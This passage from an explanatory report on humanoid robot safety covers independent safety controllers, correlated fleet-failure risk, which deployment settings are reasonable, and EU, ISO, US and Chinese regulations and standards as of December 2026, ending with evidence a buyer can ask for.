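With separate networks, a command from the internet or the companion app cannot reach the safety controller directly. The main computer should be able to request a stop from the safety controller, but not a higher speed limit. Digit's safety messages use a protocol called FSoE, which detects lost, late or damaged messages. Its checks are designed for accidental errors, so the robot still needs encryption or digital signatures to detect forged messages.

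Surve and colleagues recommend hard limits at the control level, combined with automatic recovery. The firmest limit is an electrical circuit. If a motor and gearbox produce 2 newton-metres per ampere, a circuit that passes at most 10 amperes limits the joint to 20 newton-metres, whatever the software commands. In the earlier example, that torque still brought the hand to 5 metres per second, so the designer also has to limit speed, for example through the gearing. Torque limits suit arms better than legs, because a knee may suddenly need a lot of torque to prevent a fall.

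Logs can reveal who changed a limit before the change injures someone, but they can't stop a dangerous movement. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone with root access could recalculate the whole chain, so the robot should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system that neither the technician nor the robot's main computer can edit.

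## When is it reasonable to deploy such robots?

Even good safeguards leave some risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. People often express that risk as an average, such as one dangerous failure a year for every 10,000 robots. But an average does not show whether the failures will come one at a time or all at once.

### Why average risk is not enough

Suppose 10,000 robots are in use, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure in any year. On average, one robot fails per year. If the failures are independent, about 37% of years have no failure, and only about one in 270 has five or more.

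Suppose instead that a single shared fault or intrusion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of striking all the robots at once. The average is still one failure a year, but there are none in almost every year and 10,000 in the rare year when it strikes.

The table adds two cases in between. The standard deviation measures how far the yearly number typically strays from the average.

| Source of the risk | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | A bad year |
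|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1 | 1 | Five or more failures, about one year in 270 |
| Mostly independent failures, but 1% of the risk comes from a cause that strikes all the robots | 1 | 10 | 10,000 failures, one year in a million |
| Ten groups of 1,000 robots, each with its own shared cause | 1 | 32 | 1,000 failures, about one year in 1,000 |
| One cause that strikes all the robots | 1 | 100 | 10,000 failures, one year in 10,000 |

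Experience can confirm a low rate of independent failures, but not of failures with a shared cause. If the 10,000 robots run for three years without a dangerous failure, those 30,000 robot-years give 95% confidence that independent failures affect no more than one robot in 10,000 a year. The same three years count as only three trials for a shared cause, so it would take 30,000 years to show with equal confidence that one occurs no more than once in 10,000 years. A maker can therefore support a rate that low only with arguments about the design. Even those arguments are difficult to make about intrusions, because a larger fleet may attract more attackers.

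Insurers need to know whether the robots they cover would fail independently or from a shared cause. If each failure costs $100,000, the average cost is $10 per robot per year, so a premium of $15 looks profitable. If failures are independent, a reserve of $1 million would almost always be enough. If they share a cause, the insurer could face claims of $1 billion in one year, equal to more than 6,000 years of premiums. The insurer might cap its payout per event, exclude shared failures or limit how many robots it covers with the same software. Buyers should check their policies for such limits.

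A regulator cannot tell the four cases apart by testing one robot. The regulator also has to ask how many robots share a software release, cloud service or AI model, and how many of those are in the same city. This matters because ambulance crews can help one injured person a year, but not hundreds in one evening. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan were milder examples of many machines failing together.

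For a household with one robot, the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 in every row of the table. But at a care company with 200 robots, a shared failure could injure residents in many rooms and leave nobody to do the robots' work. Buying from two makers would help if they don't use the same AI model or cloud service. The company also needs enough staff to manage without robots for a while.

### Comparing settings

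The same robot can be acceptable in one place and too dangerous in another. The table compares five settings.

| Setting | Who is exposed | Who can reach the robot | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory | Technicians who enter for maintenance | Staff, contractors and intruders on the factory network | The fence, then a power cut |
| Shared warehouse | Trained workers close to the robot | The same people, plus temporary workers | A safety controller, or a worker with a stop button if the failure is slow |
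| Public street | Anyone, including children | Any passer-by, as well as intruders through the cloud | A safety controller, with remote staff for slow problems |
| Private home | Residents and guests, perhaps a toddler | Residents, visitors, neighbours in Bluetooth range, remote operators and intruders through the cloud | A safety controller, and perhaps nobody else in the room |
| Care home | People who may be unable to step back | Staff, residents, visitors and service engineers | A safety controller, and staff if they are nearby |

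A fence protects people well because it shares no software with the robot. If an intruder took over 10,000 fenced robots, the owners might lose machines and production, but few people would get hurt. Factories can therefore reasonably use humanoids now, if the fence is strong enough to contain a falling robot and technicians cut the power before they go in.

In a shared warehouse, the employer can train everyone who works near the robot and keep visitors out. Deploying a robot there is reasonable once it has an independent safety controller and a record of stopping safely near people. New robots such as Digit 5 don't have that record yet.

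Operators cannot train everyone on a street to be around a robot. A light, slow robot may still be acceptable there, because most pedestrians can walk around it. A heavy humanoid needs stronger evidence of safety, because it could fall on someone who has not agreed to be near it.

Deployment is even harder to justify in homes. A small kitchen leaves no room for a long stopping distance, so the robot has to rely on low weight, low force and padding. Researchers have mostly measured how falls damage robots rather than how they injure the people they fall on, so there is little evidence yet that it is safe to leave a heavy two-legged robot alone with a small child.

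Robots could bring some of their largest benefits in care homes, but the residents are also the most fragile people. Whether it is reasonable to deploy one there depends on the task. A robot that carries laundry along an empty corridor at night exposes residents to much less risk than one that lifts them out of bed.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), suggests limiting the range of motion and grip strength of robots that lift elderly people. More generally, it recommends giving a robot only the abilities its job requires, so that a hacker can do less with it. By that rule, a buyer should first ask whether the job needs legs. If the floor is level, a robot on a wide, wheeled base can carry the laundry and won't fall over if its battery disconnects.

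### Positions on deployment

Supporters of faster deployment point to the harm that robots could prevent. If each of the 10,000 robots had a 1 in 100 chance per year of preventing an injury to a worker, for example by lifting heavy boxes, they would prevent an average of 100 injuries a year. If each dangerous failure injured one person, the robots would cause an average of one injury a year. Perlo and colleagues want stricter rules, but they also expect robots to fill farm and factory jobs as working-age populations shrink.

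China is pushing for rapid deployment. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a government initiative launched in June. The initiative aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand.

Most of these benefits, however, are still forecasts. Most humanoids still go into entertainment, research and similar uses, so a child in an amusement park may be put at risk by a robot that doesn't protect anyone from injury. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Because the number of robots is growing fast, a flaw they share may also be discovered only when 10,000 of them are in use, rather than 100.

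Vermeer and colleagues think that the benefits outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing good practice could control the risks if companies applied it properly. But they warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough computing power to run an AI model as capable as a person. The measures they suggest include allowing updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.

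Companies often don't apply good practice, though. Only about half of the recorded robot flaws have a confirmed fix, and Unitree used to protect its robots' Bluetooth setup with one shared key. Some dangers have no established practice. For example, a humanoid falls if someone cuts its power. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. It also found that standards lag behind the technology.

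Perlo and colleagues argue that existing tests do not suit robots that act with great autonomy and keep learning. They call for new rules that make testing and certification mandatory and clarify liability. Industry standards could provide guidance in the meantime, since legislation takes longer.

Software updates complicate certification because a certificate covers only the version that inspectors tested. Requiring a new certificate for every update could delay urgent security fixes by months, but without that requirement, a certified robot may soon be running software that inspectors never tested. A separate safety controller that rarely changes is easier to certify, but its certificate shows only that the robot stays within its limits, not that it makes good decisions within them.

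Vanderelst and Winfield, who made a helpful robot harmful by adding a minus sign to its code, conclude that regulation is needed because engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse. A technical safeguard cannot stop a maker who is willing to remove it, but the threat of fines or prison might. That threat is weaker against an anonymous intruder abroad, and it does not always deter companies, as Volkswagen showed when it illegally cheated in emissions tests. But laws can also require makers to build robots that are harder to attack, which helps even against intruders the police never find.

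Others would ban robots from manufacturers in certain countries, above all China. A manufacturer can change all its robots through a software update, and a government might force it to do so. Inspecting the current software cannot rule this out. Vermeer and colleagues share this concern and warn of spying and sabotage if Chinese companies become the main suppliers to the United States. They suggest stronger supply chains, support for American manufacturers, and security standards for all manufacturers, rather than a general ban on Chinese robots.

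A ban on Chinese robots would remove most of the supply, because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. It also would not fix ordinary security mistakes, since American robots such as Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 have had them. A narrower rule could keep foreign-controlled robots out of military bases and power stations. Vermeer and colleagues would ban even specialised robots, whatever their country of origin, from the most critical sites, such as military command centres.

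### European rules in December 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation is the broadest of the new rules, but it applies only from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive remains in force, and dealers may go on selling robots that makers placed on the EU market before that date. The official text published by the European Union (2026) addresses all four causes of failure:

- For random and systematic faults, neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation.
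- For intrusion, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts, where the risks call for it.
- For deliberate misadjustment, the control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard. The machine must also record changes to its software and configuration, including authorised ones.

Some of the regulation's requirements are difficult for humanoids to meet. For example, no moving part may fall if the power fails, but a two-legged robot will fall if its battery disconnects. Where current technology cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible. It is more flexible about emergency stops, which may trigger protective movements, so a robot could sit down when stopped.

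Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a "defined task and movement space". This space is obvious for a welding robot, but the maker of a robot that can do any household chore might have to define it by permitted rooms, speeds and forces instead of a path. The regulation also directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is a good reason not to make an operator's sustained attention the main safeguard.

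The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These could include a system that learns to detect people, but might not include the model that decides how to carry a kettle, because that model's purpose is not safety. The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, which other EU laws cover, so it may not apply to every home humanoid.

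In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This should reduce the overlap between the two laws, which Perlo and colleagues had criticised. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

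CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the start of the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027 because manufacturers lacked the technical standards needed to comply. European trade unions objected in CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, arguing that workers need protection from cyberattacks and unpredictable AI. July's amendments left the starting date at 20 January, the date also given in a Spanish trade press article, Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*.

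The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including connected robots. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) gives 11 September 2026 as the date from which makers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Those reports could begin to show how often criminals attack robots, which counts of flaws do not show. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

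### Standards, and rules in the United States and China

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has more detailed requirements for safety functions than before and also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. It does not solve the problem of a robot that falls when it loses power.

An early proposal for ISO 25785-1, circulated by the British trade association MTA, stated that no ISO safety standard existed for industrial robots that must balance. The new standard is meant to fill that gap. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, with further votes required before publication. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It could therefore apply in a factory or warehouse, but not in a shop open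 to customers.

For homes and other non-industrial settings, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, from 2014. Its revision was still unpublished in April 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*.

In the United States, general laws apply to humanoids. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous consumer products. These laws can cover any of the four causes, but they don't specify how a humanoid should come to a stop or resist hacking. In September 2025, Vermeer and colleagues urged the government to create institutions dedicated to managing the risks of robots, modelled on those for aviation.

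China is writing rules specifically for humanoids. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the market regulator recently approved six national standards. The article names only one, a voluntary standard on how robots perceive their surroundings.

Mandatory standards are at an earlier stage. China's industry ministry (MIIT) proposed nine on 2 December in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), with comments open until 9 December. They include standards for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The ethics standard would require each robot to have a tamper-proof identity code, encrypted storage of biometric data and a button that switches off its emotional mode.

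The science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines on 30 November. They call for ways to intervene manually, transfer control and stop a robot, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). However, a stop command won't help if the failure happens faster than a person can give the command. For robots used by children, elderly people and people with disabilities, the guidelines also warn against over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

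| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Causes it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | All four |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; main requirements follow on 11 December 2027 | Intrusion, and software mistakes that let intruders in |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Random and systematic faults, and intrusion that affects safety |
| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation | Random and systematic faults |
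| US general safety laws | In force | Potentially all four, but without detailed requirements for humanoids |
| China's mandatory humanoid standards | Proposed | Random and systematic faults in the electrical and mechanical standards; data theft and traceability in the ethics standard |

### What a buyer can ask for

In the EU, a maker must declare that its machine meets the legal requirements. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) describes a compromise under which anyone could open this declaration online without logging in. But the maker writes the declaration itself, so a buyer also needs the evidence behind it.

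| Evidence to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|
| Stop and fall tests while the robot walks with its heaviest load | A video of someone stopping a robot that is standing still |
| The calculated failure rate of each safety function, with a list of the sensors and power supplies it shares with the main computer | A claim that the robot has backup systems |
| Hours of use, falls, injuries and human interventions in a similar setting | A successful demonstration without the number of attempts |
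| The number of robots on the same software release, the update plan and a test with the cloud disconnected | An average failure rate |
| An outside security test, the time taken to fix each flaw and the date when security updates will end | The absence of reported attacks |
| A list of who can change each limit, the factory calibration values and a log that the buyer can store separately | A password on the settings menu |
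| The number of robots per remote operator and the share of time that a person steers | A promise that a human is always in control |
| A written statement of who pays if one fault strikes many robots | Insurance that covers only isolated accidents |

A new robot model will not have years of operating data. A company can start with a few robots behind a barrier and let them work near people only after they have run for a period agreed in advance without a dangerous failure. This will reveal common faults but not rare ones that all the robots share, so the company still needs a safety controller and a plan for losing all its robots at once.

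Most households cannot judge a security test or a failure-rate calculation, so they depend on regulators, insurers and consumer organisations to do it. They can still ask the seller to stop the robot while it is walking with a full load, and find out how long the maker will supply security updates.
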